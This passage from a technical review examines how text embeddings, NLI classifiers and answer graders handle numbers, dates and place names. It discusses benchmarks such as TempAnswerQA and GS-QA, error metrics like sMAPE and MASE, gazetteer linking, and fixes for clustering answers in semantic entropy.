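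Most of the LLM-based vectors therefore contain the number, at least approximately. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) also recovered numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, although principal components explained less than 40% of the variation among the vectors. The underlying language models also represent a number's size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear regression recovered the logarithm of a number from the internal states of Mistral-7B, with an R² above 0.998 on artificial text and 0.51 on scientific papers.

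Cosine similarity gives every coordinate the same weight, so a number that affects only a small part of the vector has little influence on the score. Opitz and Michail tried reweighting the coordinates by training a regression on the absolute differences between two embeddings, but agreement with physical distance rose by only 3 points. This small gain is consistent with the high R² values. If a number is spread over many coordinates, a program has to decode each number before subtracting, and a weighted sum of absolute differences can't do that.

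#### Training on topical similarity

Embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, and a number seldom decides whether two training texts count as similar. Deng and colleagues consider this the main cause, and Opitz and Michail also suspect the training objective. Training on more text from a number-heavy field doesn't seem to be enough. Fin-E5, which had additional financial training, scored 51.7% on the original integers, compared with 51.5% for the model it came from.

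Better evidence comes from changing the training task. In *TabEmbed*, Qiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3 embedding models on table rows written out as sentences. Each training query stated a condition, such as a price below 50.25, and the model learned to rank a row that met the condition above similar rows that violated it. Search quality was measured with nDCG@10, which is highest when the right results fill the top ten places. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.2 to 75.8, with the same architecture and vector length. Part of the gain surely comes from learning the table format and the non-numerical conditions. In the smallest model, queries with only numerical conditions still scored 46.4 after training, compared with 84.6 for queries about categories.

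#### Splitting numbers into tokens

A tokeniser may split "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100", none of which shows the size of the full number. Deng and colleagues blame such splits for the poor results on decimals, long integers and numbers with commas. They also found that accuracy falls as the number of significant digits rises.

One exception to the pattern is that numbers like "0.8" and "8.3" have the same length and usually split in the same way, yet average accuracy was 61.6% for the first format and 51.5% for the second. Perhaps the first is easier because only one digit varies. Spelling numbers out as words helped most models only slightly, and the largest gain was about three points, for NV-Embed-v2. This experiment compared accuracy on digits with accuracy on words, so it doesn't show whether "24" and "twenty-four" have similar vectors. Giving each digit its own token doesn't solve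 the problem either. Qwen3-Embedding's tokeniser does this, and the model's similarities still follow the characters.

Tokenisation may matter more for calculation than for judging whether two sentences match. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a way to supply a number's value alongside its tokens, which improved the arithmetic of generative models.

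Models may also do worse on rare numbers, because they have fewer chances to learn them. Deng and colleagues split the numbers into frequent and rare ones, using the length of a token's vector as a sign of frequency, and found no consistent difference between the groups. However, short vectors indicate frequent numbers in the 2025 version of the paper and long vectors do in the 2026 version, so it is unclear which group is which. The groups differ by three or four points for three of the four LLM-based models in this experiment.

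#### Pooling many tokens into one vector

A sentence embedding combines all its tokens, so the rest of the sentence can outweigh the number. The shareholding experiment fits this explanation. When Deng and colleagues shortened their questions to the form "Which number is above 200?" and used bare numbers as answers, accuracy rose from about 51% to 57% for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and from 52% to 57% for NV-Embed-v2, but four of the five encoders did slightly worse. Qiang and colleagues observed this effect in long texts. When they added 30 irrelevant columns to each table row, the search quality of the original Qwen3 model fell from about 64% to below 55%, while their retrained model stayed above 75%.

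Deng and colleagues suggest that embeddings may need more capacity, but Opitz and Michail found no link between vector length and performance on measurements, and Qiang and colleagues obtained their gains without longer vectors. Keeping a separate vector for every token isn't a complete solution either. The search model ColBERT does this and, much like BERTScore, adds up the best match for each query token. Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, point out that a number is usually only one or two tokens of a query, so good matches on the other tokens can outweigh it.

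### Embeddings trained to register numbers

Fujimaki and Kato modified ColBERT in two ways. They added a small network that multiplies the vectors of number tokens in the query by a learned factor, which can strengthen an important number or weaken an incidental one, such as a model number. They also added training that moves sentences that meet a numerical condition closer to the query and other sentences further away. On FinQuant, a set of sentences from news articles, the modified model scored 0.59 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for a ColBERT model trained on the same data. The score fell to 0.55 without the multiplier and to 0.52 without the additional training.

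That training may not have taught the model much about size. A version that rewarded matching units and ignored whether the value met the condition worked at least as well as versions that used the value. Training on FinQuant alone also lowered the model's score on MS MARCO, a general search test, to 0.268, compared with 0.376 for ordinary ColBERT. Mixing general queries into the training raised it to 0.356. An earlier system, DeepQuant, also reached 0.59 on FinQuant by extracting the quantities with a separate program and comparing them outside the text embedding.

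Banerjee and Usbeck's MOLDCAST comes closer to what an evaluator needs because it is designed to find sentences that contradict each other. It adds a second set of learned vectors to an ordinary embedding and scores a pair as cos(q, d) + αK(q, d), where K grows with the squared distance between the two texts' added vectors. A pair with the same topic but different facts should therefore score highest. On the Wikipedia pairs, MOLDCAST ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for 39.9% of queries, compared with 1.2% for plain cosine, which rewards agreement.

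To test what the added vectors encode, Banerjee and Usbeck put the numbers from 1 to 100 into five sentence templates, in digits and in words. The same number in two different templates produced only about 5% as much conflict as two different numbers, so the vectors depend mostly on the number and little on the sentence around it. They are worse at matching digits with words. The nearest number in digits was the right one for roughly a quarter of the spelled-out numbers, compared with one in a hundred by guessing. That rate would still leave many false splits.

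The size of the numbers made no difference, so the conflict between 6 and 7 was as large as that between 6 and 90. This would suit a question that calls for an exact year, but not one that allows a tolerance, because in this model "about 1,200" conflicts with "1,250" as much as "1,200" does with "9,000".

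## Dates and durations: the TempAnswerQA test

A program can convert a date or a duration to a number and measure how far an answer is from the correct one. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, used this method to compare ways of grading answers about time. Their dataset, TempAnswerQA, has 3,434 questions, and every answer is a date, an age or some other duration.

The researchers selected the questions by hand from two existing benchmarks. TempTabQA supplied 1,737 questions about tables from Wikipedia, such as how many years the actor Art Carney worked from 1939 onwards. Most of these answers are a number of years, and 305 are calendar years. The other 1,697 questions come from Test of Time, which combines time arithmetic with questions about randomly generated facts. The researchers labelled each question with the unit and format of its answer so that a program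 could parse the answer. They left out 115 answers that are hard to score as a single number, such as date ranges and "every first Monday of the month".

Six open models from the Llama 3, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 families answered the questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Much better models have appeared since, so the results are more useful for judging the scores than for judging current models.

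### BERTScore and exact match

Abbood and colleagues rejected BERTScore because it barely reacts to the value of a number. When the expected answer is "1", a perfect match scores 1, but "2" scores 0.9998, "10" scores 0.9992 and "100" scores 0.9987. A threshold of 0.99 would accept all three wrong answers. The scores fall as the numbers get larger, but this may only reflect the extra digits. If the tokeniser keeps each number whole, each text has one token to match and the score is the cosine between two token embeddings, so averaging over many tokens can't explain the high scores. The test is tiny and includes no years or full dates, but its results agree with the near-identical embeddings of sentences about 500 and 501 shares.

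Exact match has the opposite fault, because every wrong answer gets the same zero. In the paper's example, one question asks how many hours before anaesthesia with halothane a patient should stop taking the drug levodopa, and the reference answer is 8. Another asks for the time difference between two people in the US Eastern and Pacific zones, which is 3 hours. Model A answers 8 and 5, and model B answers 24 and 3. Both get 50% under exact match, although A's one error is 2 hours and B's is 16. (The paper gives B's error as 8 hours, which is a slip.)

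The size of an error only roughly indicates how serious it is. Stopping a drug four hours too early may have very different consequences from stopping it four hours too late, but the absolute error is four hours in both cases.

### Percentage errors and the year zero

Abbood and colleagues borrowed two scores from forecasting. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the sum of the two values and averages the results:

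sMAPE = (100% / n) Σ |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)

Here y is the reference answer, ŷ is the model's answer and n is the number of questions. The score runs from 0 to 100%, and an answer that the program can't parse counts as 100%.

One TempTabQA question asks how old the handball player Emilie Arntzen was when she started playing for her first senior club. Qwen2.5-7B answered 6, and the correct answer is 16, so the sMAPE is 10/22, or 45%. An answer of 26 would also be ten years off, but its sMAPE would be 10/42, or 24%. Although the "s" stands for "symmetric", sMAPE penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size.

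The same model answered that the racing driver Jenson Button won his first championship in 2018, when the correct year was 2009. The sMAPE for those two years is 9/4,027, or 0.2%. The model would have had to answer roughly the year 753 to get the 45% error of the handball answer.

The percentage is small because calendar years are counted from about two thousand years ago. If people counted years from 2000, the two answers would be 18 and 9, and the same mistake would give an error of 33%. Unlike a duration, a calendar year has no real zero. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* makes the general point that percentage errors are relevant only for data with a meaningful zero.

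Abbood and colleagues therefore left dates out of sMAPE, including the calendar years in TempTabQA. They seem to have kept the calendar years in Test of Time. Of its 1,697 questions, 1,369 have an sMAPE, which is the total minus the 328 with full dates as answers. They also describe a group of answers "around 2000" among those measured in years. A model that got every one of these wrong by a decade would have an sMAPE of only about 0.25% on each.

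### Scaled errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids the problem because it uses only differences between values, so it doesn't matter where the calendar starts. Hyndman and Koehler introduced it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, where they divided a forecast's errors by the average error of a simple benchmark forecast. For question answering, Abbood and colleagues say that they divide by the mean absolute deviation of the dataset, which is the average distance of the reference answers from their mean Ȳ. That would be:

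MASE = Σ |ŷ − y| / Σ |y − Ȳ|

The formula printed in the paper is different:

MASE = (1/n) Σ ( |ŷ − y| / |y − Ȳ| )

The printed version divides each error by the distance between that question's reference answer and the mean of the answers in the same unit. If the mean age in a dataset is 30, answering 6 instead of 16 gives 10/14, or about 0.7. The same ten-year error gives 10/1, or 10, when the reference answer is 31, so one question with an answer near the mean can dominate the average score. If the reference answer is exactly 30, the score is undefined.

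The paper's example fits the printed formula. Button's nine-year error is scaled to 5.12, which implies a divisor of 1.76 years. That can hardly be the average deviation of calendar years that span many decades, but it could be the distance between 2009 and the mean year. A program that always answers with the mean should score exactly 1 under either formula, because its error equals the divisor. But the paper's mean baseline scores between 0.26 and 123.88 depending on the subset, so it presumably used a different mean.

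### How the rankings change

Across all runs, the rank correlation between sMAPE and exact match is −0.82 on Test of Time and −0.92 on TempTabQA. The correlations are negative because a lower error is better. For MASE, they are only −0.39 and −0.40. Abbood and colleagues average each model's results over eight runs, one for each combination of four data subsets and two prompting methods. The last column below uses the median of the eight MASE values instead.

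| Model | Exact match | sMAPE | MASE, mean | MASE, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Llama-3.1-8B rises from last place under exact match to second under MASE. The researchers note that the two Llama models are the only ones not trained on synthetic data, and suspect that such data distorts which dates and durations a model treats as plausible. The medians give little support to this explanation, since they reproduce the exact-match ranking except that the last two models swap places. Most of the changes in rank come from a few extreme runs, such as a MASE of 27.06 for Phi-4-mini on one subset, and the printed formula can produce values like this from a handful of questions.

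Unreadable answers also affect the rankings. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the program couldn't parse 512 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,737 answers to TempTabQA. MASE leaves such answers out, so they don't worsen the model's score, whereas sMAPE counts each as a 100% error.

Unreadable answers may explain why Qwen2.5-14B overtakes Llama-3.3-70B under sMAPE. On TempTabQA without worked examples, 320 of Llama's answers were unreadable, compared with 37 of Qwen's. If those answers were spread evenly over the question types, they account for about 18 of Llama's 21 points of error and 2 of Qwen's 9. Llama was probably closer to the truth on the answers that the program could read. Qwen's advantage seems to come from following the required format, though Abbood and colleagues recommend it to people who care more about keeping errors small than about getting exact answers.

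### When one off is also right

In both datasets, the most common numerical error is being off by exactly 1. This accounts for 49% of numerical errors in TempTabQA and 12% in Test of Time, while being off by 2 accounts for 7% and 5%. The unit varies between questions, so an error of 1 can mean one year, one day or one second.

Some of these answers are defensible. A person born in 1950 was either 39 or 40 at an event in 1990, depending on their birthday. The reference answer to the question about Art Carney's career is 54 years, which implies that he stopped in 1993. If he began in December 1939 and stopped in January 1993, he worked for just over 53 years. Counting every calendar year in which he worked gives 55.

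Others are plain mistakes, such as giving 2010 as the year of Button's championship. Calendar years make up 18% of the TempTabQA questions but only 6% of its off-by-one errors, which is consistent with durations causing most of these errors. In Test of Time, "trick" questions about whether to count the first or last day make up 7% of the data and 22% of the off-by-one errors. If the question states which days to count, only one answer is right. Abbood and colleagues don't report how many of the off-by-one answers are defensible, so the 49% is an upper limit.

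They argue that sMAPE and MASE give these errors an adequate weight. But a partial penalty is wrong in both cases, because a defensible answer should get full credit and a wrong year should get none. The sMAPE penalty also depends on the length of the duration. It is 0.9% for answering 55 instead of 54, and 33% for answering 2 instead of 1.

A list of acceptable answers for each question would handle this better. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such lists for ambiguous formats. Its LLM grader accepts any valid reading of a date like 5/4/2025, which can mean 5 April or 4 May. For date arithmetic, the day, month and year must all match one of the listed answers, but the answer can be in any format. This rule is safer than a general tolerance of 1, which would also accept wrong calendar years.

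Models sometimes treat a clear question as ambiguous. *ChronoSense* (2025) asked whether two events began in the same year and ended in the same year. GPT-4o had the years for both events, 2016 to 2017, but did not conclude that they matched because it didn't have the exact dates.

Even when a date is unambiguous, a grader has to recognise it in different formats. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tried grading answers with a search for the reference string, the answer-equivalence classifier BEM and the language model Flan-T5-XXL. None reliably matched dates in different formats, such as "11-11-1995" and "11th of November 1995", so the researchers wrote their own date-matching score. When they used it to grade six models on dating historical events, accuracy was 27% to 75% lower for the exact day than for the year. A grader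 that accepted a bare year for a full date would have hidden much of that drop.

*Date Fragments* (2025) includes 1,500 questions on whether two differently written dates, such as "20251403" and "March 14th 2025", are the same. These questions could test a comparison function directly. The paper is mainly about how tokenisers often split a date into pieces that don't correspond to its year, month and day.

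### What NLI classifiers know about time

Bidirectional entailment depends on an NLI classifier, and classifiers with general training seem to learn only a little about dates. In *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions*, Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras (2021) wrote pairs such as "They got married in March" and "They got married before July", where the first sentence entails the second. They tested RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large classifiers trained on MultiNLI. Both got about 52% of 6,140 pairs right, compared with 40% for always choosing the most common label. Kuhn and colleagues used the same kind of DeBERTa-large classifier to cluster answers.

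Another set pairs an event that lasted "from 12 PM to 5 PM" with claims that it took 5, 6 or 50 hours, to test whether a classifier detects small errors as well as large ones. Thukral and colleagues conclude that the classifiers can't fully reason about durations either.

In MultiNLI, 36% of the development examples contain a time term, so a shortage of dates in the training data is probably not the cause. When the researchers trained the classifiers on 16,980 ordering pairs of their own, accuracy rose above 99%. The test pairs described different events but used the same sentence patterns and lists of dates as the training pairs, so this score may not carry over to ordinary answers.

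Putting two dates in order is also harder than detecting that they differ. A classifier could fail to order March before July and still keep the two months in separate clusters. Thukral and colleagues found that the classifiers do recognise when a point in time lies within an interval. If this extends to dates of different granularity, comparing "1 October 1998" with "1998" should be one of the easier cases, but their ordering test has no such pairs.

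### Dates in embeddings

Text embeddings contain some information about time, as they do about numbers. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extracted a time dimension from the embeddings of speeches, without date labels, that correlated strongly with the speeches' release dates. Changes in language over the years could produce part of this signal, although the signal persisted in preliminary checks. Placing a whole speech in roughly the right period is also much easier than distinguishing "1988" from "1989" in two otherwise identical sentences.

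Cosine similarity has a further disadvantage for dates. It is the same in both directions, so it can't express that a day lies within a year but a year doesn't lie within a day. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, trained a separate encoder to capture this difference. To produce the training labels, they convert each time expression to an interval of days and replace it with a normal distribution that has the same mean μ and variance σ². An interval of L days has a variance of L²/12, so a year is much wider than a day. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the first distribution to the second and turn it into a score of 1/(1 + D):

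D = ½ ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

Identical intervals score 1. For other pairs, the formula gives these values:

| First expression | Second expression | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1998 | 1998 | 0.148 |
| 1998 | 1 October 1998 | 0.00001 |
| 1 October 1998 | 1999 | 0.102 |
| 31 December 1998 | 1998 | 0.127 |
| 1988 | 1989 | 0.143 |

These labels suit a search engine, which only has to rank 1998 above 1999 for a query about October 1998. They would work badly for judging answers, because the wrong year in the last row scores higher than the correct match between 31 December 1998 and 1998. No single threshold can accept the correct match and reject the wrong year.

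The encoder improved search when Hassani and colleagues added its score to the cosine similarity of four existing embedding models. They tested the combination on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, rose from between 0.30 and 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.54, so the original similarities were missing information about time.

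Hassani and colleagues also replaced the encoder with SUTime, a rule-based program that converts time expressions to dates. On TimeQA, all four embedding models scored lower with SUTime than with cosine similarity alone, which they take as evidence that the trained encoder represents time better. But SUTime alone scored 0.47 on TimeQA, higher than any of the four models alone, so the drop may be due to how the scores were combined. On TempReason, a benchmark of date arithmetic and event times, SUTime beat the trained encoder with all four models, which they attribute to the regular form of the benchmark's questions. Short answers to "when" questions are often just as regular, so it is worth trying to parse their dates before clustering them.

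## Places: containment, distance and direction

Unlike most dates, places can't be put on a single line. A place has a position on a globe, can lie inside other places, and may share its name with a town on another continent. The table compares four pairs of answers by the words they share and by the distance between the places they name. Word-overlap F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer.

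| Relation | Answers | Word-overlap F1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place, two names | "Bombay" and "Mumbai" | 0 | 0 km |
| One place inside another | "Los Angeles" and "California" | 0 | Over 300 km to the middle of the state |
| Neighbouring towns | "Tornio" (Finland) and "Haparanda" (Sweden) | 0 | About 2 km |
| Two places, one name | "Sydney" (Australia) and "Sydney" (Canada) | 1 | About 17,000 km |

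Measuring the distance between places correctly matches the two names for Mumbai and distinguishes the two Sydneys. But it puts Los Angeles closer to San Diego, a different city, than to the middle of California, the state it is in. It also makes Tornio and Haparanda look interchangeable, although they are in different countries.

### How GS-QA scores answers

*GS-QA* (Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores names, locations, directions and numbers separately. It has 2,800 questions about the United States, 100 for each of 28 templates. One template asks where to find the nearest place of some kind, such as the restaurant nearest to Alaska Pacific University. Others ask for a place within a given distance, in a compass direction, towards a second place, or in a region. Each template has a query that computes the right answers from OpenStreetMap, a public map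 database. Twelve templates ask mainly for a name, eight for a location, two for a direction and six for a count, distance, area or length.

A language model first sorts each answer into fields such as name, address and angle. Saeedan and colleagues score names by word-overlap F1. They chose it over BERTScore because they consider exact matching necessary for names and addresses, but word overlap is looser than exact matching. "Silver Lake" and "Crystal Lake" share one of their two words, which gives an F1 of 0.5. That is high enough to count as correct when the researchers estimate how many answers each system got right.

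Locations get two scores, an F1 for the address and a distance error. A geocoder, which converts addresses to coordinates, locates the address the model gave. The distance error is the distance from there to the correct position, divided by 500 km and capped at 1, so an error of 0.01 means 5 km.

For directions, the angle error is the smaller angle between the two answers, divided by 180°:

angle error = min(|a − b|, 360° − |a − b|) / 180°

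The second term is needed because 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart. For a random guess, the smaller angle is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°, so it averages 90° and the expected error is 0.5. When a question has several right answers, the benchmark keeps the best match. If k right answers lie in independent random directions, the expected error of a guess falls to 1/(k + 1), or 0.25 for three right answers.

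Saeedan and colleagues also convert each angle to one of eight compass directions and check whether the two match. Angles only 1° apart can therefore fail to match, such as 22° (north) and 23° (northeast), while 23° and 67° match because both count as northeast. The researchers warn that the sorting step may also record "north" as 90°, which is east, and give a correct answer an error of 0.5.

Numeric answers get a relative error, |ŷ − y| / y, again capped at 1. The prompt required models to round every number to the nearest ten, which penalizes models that count small numbers correctly. A model that correctly counted four museums would have to answer "zero" and get an error of 1. If it counted twelve, it would answer "ten", and its error of 0.17 would exceed the researchers' limit of 0.1 for a correct answer.

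### Results on GS-QA

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral-3. Each model answered in three ways: directly, with records retrieved by text embedding, and with the result of a database query it wrote itself. Sonnet 4.6 with database queries did best, and the researchers estimated that 44.2% of its answers were correct.

| Answer type | Score | Sonnet 4.6, direct | Sonnet 4.6, with queries | Random answers |
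|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | F1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Location | Address F1 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Location | Distance error | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Direction of any match within range | Angle error | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Direction of the nearest match | Angle error | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Count within range | Relative error | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Distance to a match within range | Relative error | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
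| Total area | Relative error | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

The scores exclude unanswered questions. With queries, Sonnet answered only 67% of the name questions and 33% of the area questions, so its advantage on those comes partly from skipping questions.

The two location scores give conflicting results on whether queries help. On questions about the closest place in a given compass direction, queries raised Sonnet's address F1 from 0.17 to 0.49 but doubled its distance error from 0.14 to 0.28. A direct answer may name something near the place in the question, so even a wrong one would be only a short distance off. The random answers support this explanation, because on questions that asked where to find something within a given distance and direction, their distance error was 0.12, lower than that of any of the nine systems. A low distance error on such questions is therefore weak evidence that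 a model found the right place.

### One distance, several questions

The great-circle distance is the shortest path between two points along the Earth's surface. With latitudes φ, longitudes λ and an Earth radius R of 6,371 km, it is:

d = 2R arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) )

Wellington lies at about 41.29° S, 174.78° E, and the neighbouring city of Lower Hutt at 41.21° S, 174.91° E. The latitudes differ by 0.08° and the longitudes by 0.13°, so the expression under the root is 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ and d is 14 km. The distance error on GS-QA's scale is 0.028.

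Suppose the reference answer is "Wellington" and the model's answer is "Lower Hutt", which is 14 km away. If the question is about the capital of New Zealand, the model's answer is wrong and should earn no credit for being close. If the question is where an earthquake had its epicentre, the answer is nearly right. If the question is which region the earthquake hit, the two answers agree, because both cities are in the Wellington Region. A grader needs an identity check for the capital, a tolerance in kilometres for the epicentre and a containment check for the region.

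Whether answers that name different places contradict each other depends on the question. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) points out that "Paris is the capital of France" contradicts "Grenoble is the capital of France", but both can be cities in France. If a model is asked for any French city, it may name Paris in some samples and Grenoble in others. Bidirectional entailment puts these answers in separate clusters, which raises the entropy even though they are all correct.

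Saeedan and colleagues leave open how much credit "California" deserves when the answer is "Los Angeles". *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of how much personal information models can infer, uses an extra verdict for such cases. Under its grading prompt, a language model should answer "less precise" if someone is from Turin and the prediction is "Italy". The prompt is less clear about "Milan, Italy". One rule gives "less precise" to a prediction with the right country and the wrong city, but another gives "no" to a different city in the same country unless the prediction serves only as a country-level match.

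### Spatial inference in NLI classifiers

There is less evidence on how similarity measures handle places than on how they handle numbers and dates. EmbedNum-1K seems to have no counterpart whose pairs of answers differ only in a place, so most of the evidence below comes from tests of related skills.

In *SpaceNLI*, Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023) tested whether NLI classifiers can reason about space. They wrote 160 patterns and filled each with different nouns to produce 32,000 problems. In one problem, John is in the garden and the garden is in the church, which entails that John is in the church. Seven classifiers that averaged more than 90% on the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets got between 54.1% and 66.5% of these problems right. Always choosing the most common label would get 36% right. The lowest score came from a DeBERTa-large classifier trained on MultiNLI, the kind that Kuhn and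 colleagues used for clustering.

The classifiers were also inconsistent. The most accurate one reached at least 95% accuracy on only 44% of the patterns, so changing a noun could change its prediction. After further training on 20 examples of each pattern, a RoBERTa classifier scored above 99%, but the test problems used the same patterns.

Most SpaceNLI problems are about everyday objects and people, and many depend on words such as "between" and "behind" that seldom matter in a one-word answer. SpaceNLI scores could therefore understate how well a classifier would cluster place names. They could also overstate it, because the problems supply the necessary geography. For example, one problem includes the fact that Los Angeles is in California and tests what follows from someone coming from California. A classifier that compares "Los Angeles" with "California" as answers has to work without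 being given that fact.

Larger language models encode more geographic knowledge, but they don't cover all places equally well. In *RULEBREAKERS* (2024), models made more mistakes on reasoning problems about a country and one of its cities when the city was little known.

### Geography in embeddings

A cut-off on cosine similarity could serve as a rough distance tolerance if the similarity of two place names reflected the distance between the places. Srinivasagan and Georges (2026), in *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings*, tested this on the names of German railway stations. The correlation between cosine similarity and great-circle distance had a magnitude of about 0.31 for BERT-base and 0.27 for BERT-large. Further training on text that included each station's coordinates raised these to 0.39 and 0.42, respectively. Both models are older encoders that were not trained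 for sentence similarity, so the figures may not hold for current embedding models.

Newer models also seem to confuse places whose names look alike. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, used the embedding model EmbeddingGemma to search for descriptions of places related to Australia. The top ten results included Austria and the New Zealand city of Nelson, but not New South Wales. Saeedan and colleagues had a similar problem with the embeddings in their retrieval systems. A few hand-written searches usually found relevant records when they named a type of cuisine, but usually didn't when they named a city.

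The vectors can contain a good deal of geographic information. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* used two pairs of places to define a direction in the embedding space of Google's text-embedding-004. The positions of other place names along such a direction correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. As with numbers, cosine similarity may still not reflect this information.

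A high correlation across the globe may also come mostly from recognising countries. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained a linear regression to predict places' coordinates from the internal states of Llama-2-7B, and it explained 88% of the variation. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country explained 96 to 97%. Within countries, the regression's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35 and with true longitude at 0.23. Llama-2 is a language model rather than an embedding model, but an embedding with the same weakness could separate Paris from Tokyo and still confuse two towns in one country.

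Models often name the right country but the wrong city. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether models could name the place at given coordinates. Gemini-2.5-Pro got the country right in 96.5% of cases but the city in only 23.0%. A comparison that detects only a wrong country would miss most of Gemini's errors.

### Linking names to a gazetteer

The practical remedy is to link each name to its entry in a gazetteer, an index of places with their coordinates and the regions that contain them. "Bombay" and "Mumbai" then lead to the same entry. If two names lead to different entries, a program can check whether one place contains the other or how far apart they are, depending on the question.

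Choosing the right gazetteer entry is the hard part. Horde-Vo and colleagues tested five text encoders with a gazetteer of 51,249 places, in which 17.1% of names were ambiguous. Each encoder received a place name with about 50 words of context and had to find the matching entry. The researchers compared searching all entries at once with narrowing the search from large regions to countries, provinces and cities. The table shows the results for EmbeddingGemma on two sets of news articles, with entry descriptions generated from the gazetteer.

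| Articles | Search | Right country | Within 161 km | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreaks | All entries at once | 70% | 53% | 1,200 km |
| Disease outbreaks | Level by level | 90% | 56% | 1,100 km |
| Local newspapers | All entries at once | 52% | 47% | 1,800 km |
| Local newspapers | Level by level | 56% | 36% | 3,800 km |

Searching level by level helped with countries but made exact locations less accurate in local newspapers, which mention many small places with common names. Horde-Vo and colleagues suspect that the encoders represent provinces poorly, so the search discards the right town along with its province. The gazetteer also deliberately left out the smallest places, so sometimes the best available entry was a larger area whose centre was far from the true location.

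A sampled answer is often a single word, so the question has to supply the context. If the question is about Nova Scotia and all ten answers are "Sydney", a program that links them all to the Australian city still clusters them correctly, because it makes the same mistake with every answer. But a grader that compares the linked entry with the Canadian reference would reject all ten.

Another approach is to have a language model write out the full name, such as "Sydney, Nova Scotia, Canada", before the lookup. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) describes a fine-tuned Llama 2-7B that did this and reached 0.98 on one set of Wikipedia articles, but notes that ambiguous and obsolete names still cause trouble. Horde-Vo and colleagues point out that gazetteers also tend to lack historical names, local nicknames and names in other languages.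 *DisasterTD* (2026) reports that street names, chain stores and public facilities are also hard to resolve from text alone.

Some place names have no suitable entry because they refer to areas without official borders. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) assigns such a name to the smallest listed place that contains the whole area. "Bay Area" becomes California, because it includes cities besides San Francisco, and "Pacific Northwest" becomes North America, because it extends into Canada. This avoids treating a vague answer as more specific than it is, but it can cause a false merge. If a grader accepts any region that contains the reference, it will accept "Bay Area" for Los Angeles, because California contains Los Angeles.

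## Numbers and dates in semantic entropy clusters

A program that computes semantic entropy usually sorts answers into clusters with an NLI classifier, so the classifier's mistakes about numbers and dates affect the score. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* describes such mistakes in a working pipeline. The paper is mainly about tuning temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's sampled answers are, so that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right. The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, the Google queries from which NQ-open comes. They sampled ten answers to each question and clustered them by bidirectional entailment with a DeBERTa classifier. An appendix lists faults they had to fix, which, as far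 as they could tell, earlier work had not addressed.

### The faults and their repairs

The classifier frequently failed to match digits with words, so "20" and "twenty" ended up in separate clusters. With dates it struggled with differences in format and often merged neighbouring days, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". The researchers also found that common marking rules penalise a full date when the reference answer is only a year. They made these changes:

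1. Rewrite every numeric answer in digits before clustering, so that "twenty" becomes "20".
2. Convert every date to the ISO 8601 format, which puts the year first, then the month and the day. The two December dates become 1988-12-20 and 1988-12-19.
3. If the question only needs a year, accept any date within that year.
4. Otherwise, compare the year, month and day with the reference answer, but only those parts that the reference gives.

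If the reference is "December 1988", both dates are correct. If it is "20 December 1988", only the first is.

Rewriting numbers as digits fully fixes the mismatch between "20" and "twenty", because the two answers become identical strings. The date conversion is less certain to work. It lets a program tell two days apart by comparing the dates field by field, but the paper doesn't say that such a program replaced the classifier. If the classifier still compares the converted dates, it may keep merging different days, since 1988-12-20 and 1988-12-19 differ in only two characters.

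Steps 3 and 4 help with marking but not with clustering, because a program that clusters sampled answers has no reference answer to set the level of detail. In the BSkyB example, step 4 would accept "1 October 1998" against the reference year 1998, but the clustering could still separate it from "1998". A program could reduce all the samples to the level of detail of the least detailed one. That would group the two BSkyB answers together, but if one sample gave only the year, it would also group "1 October 1998" with "3 March 1998".

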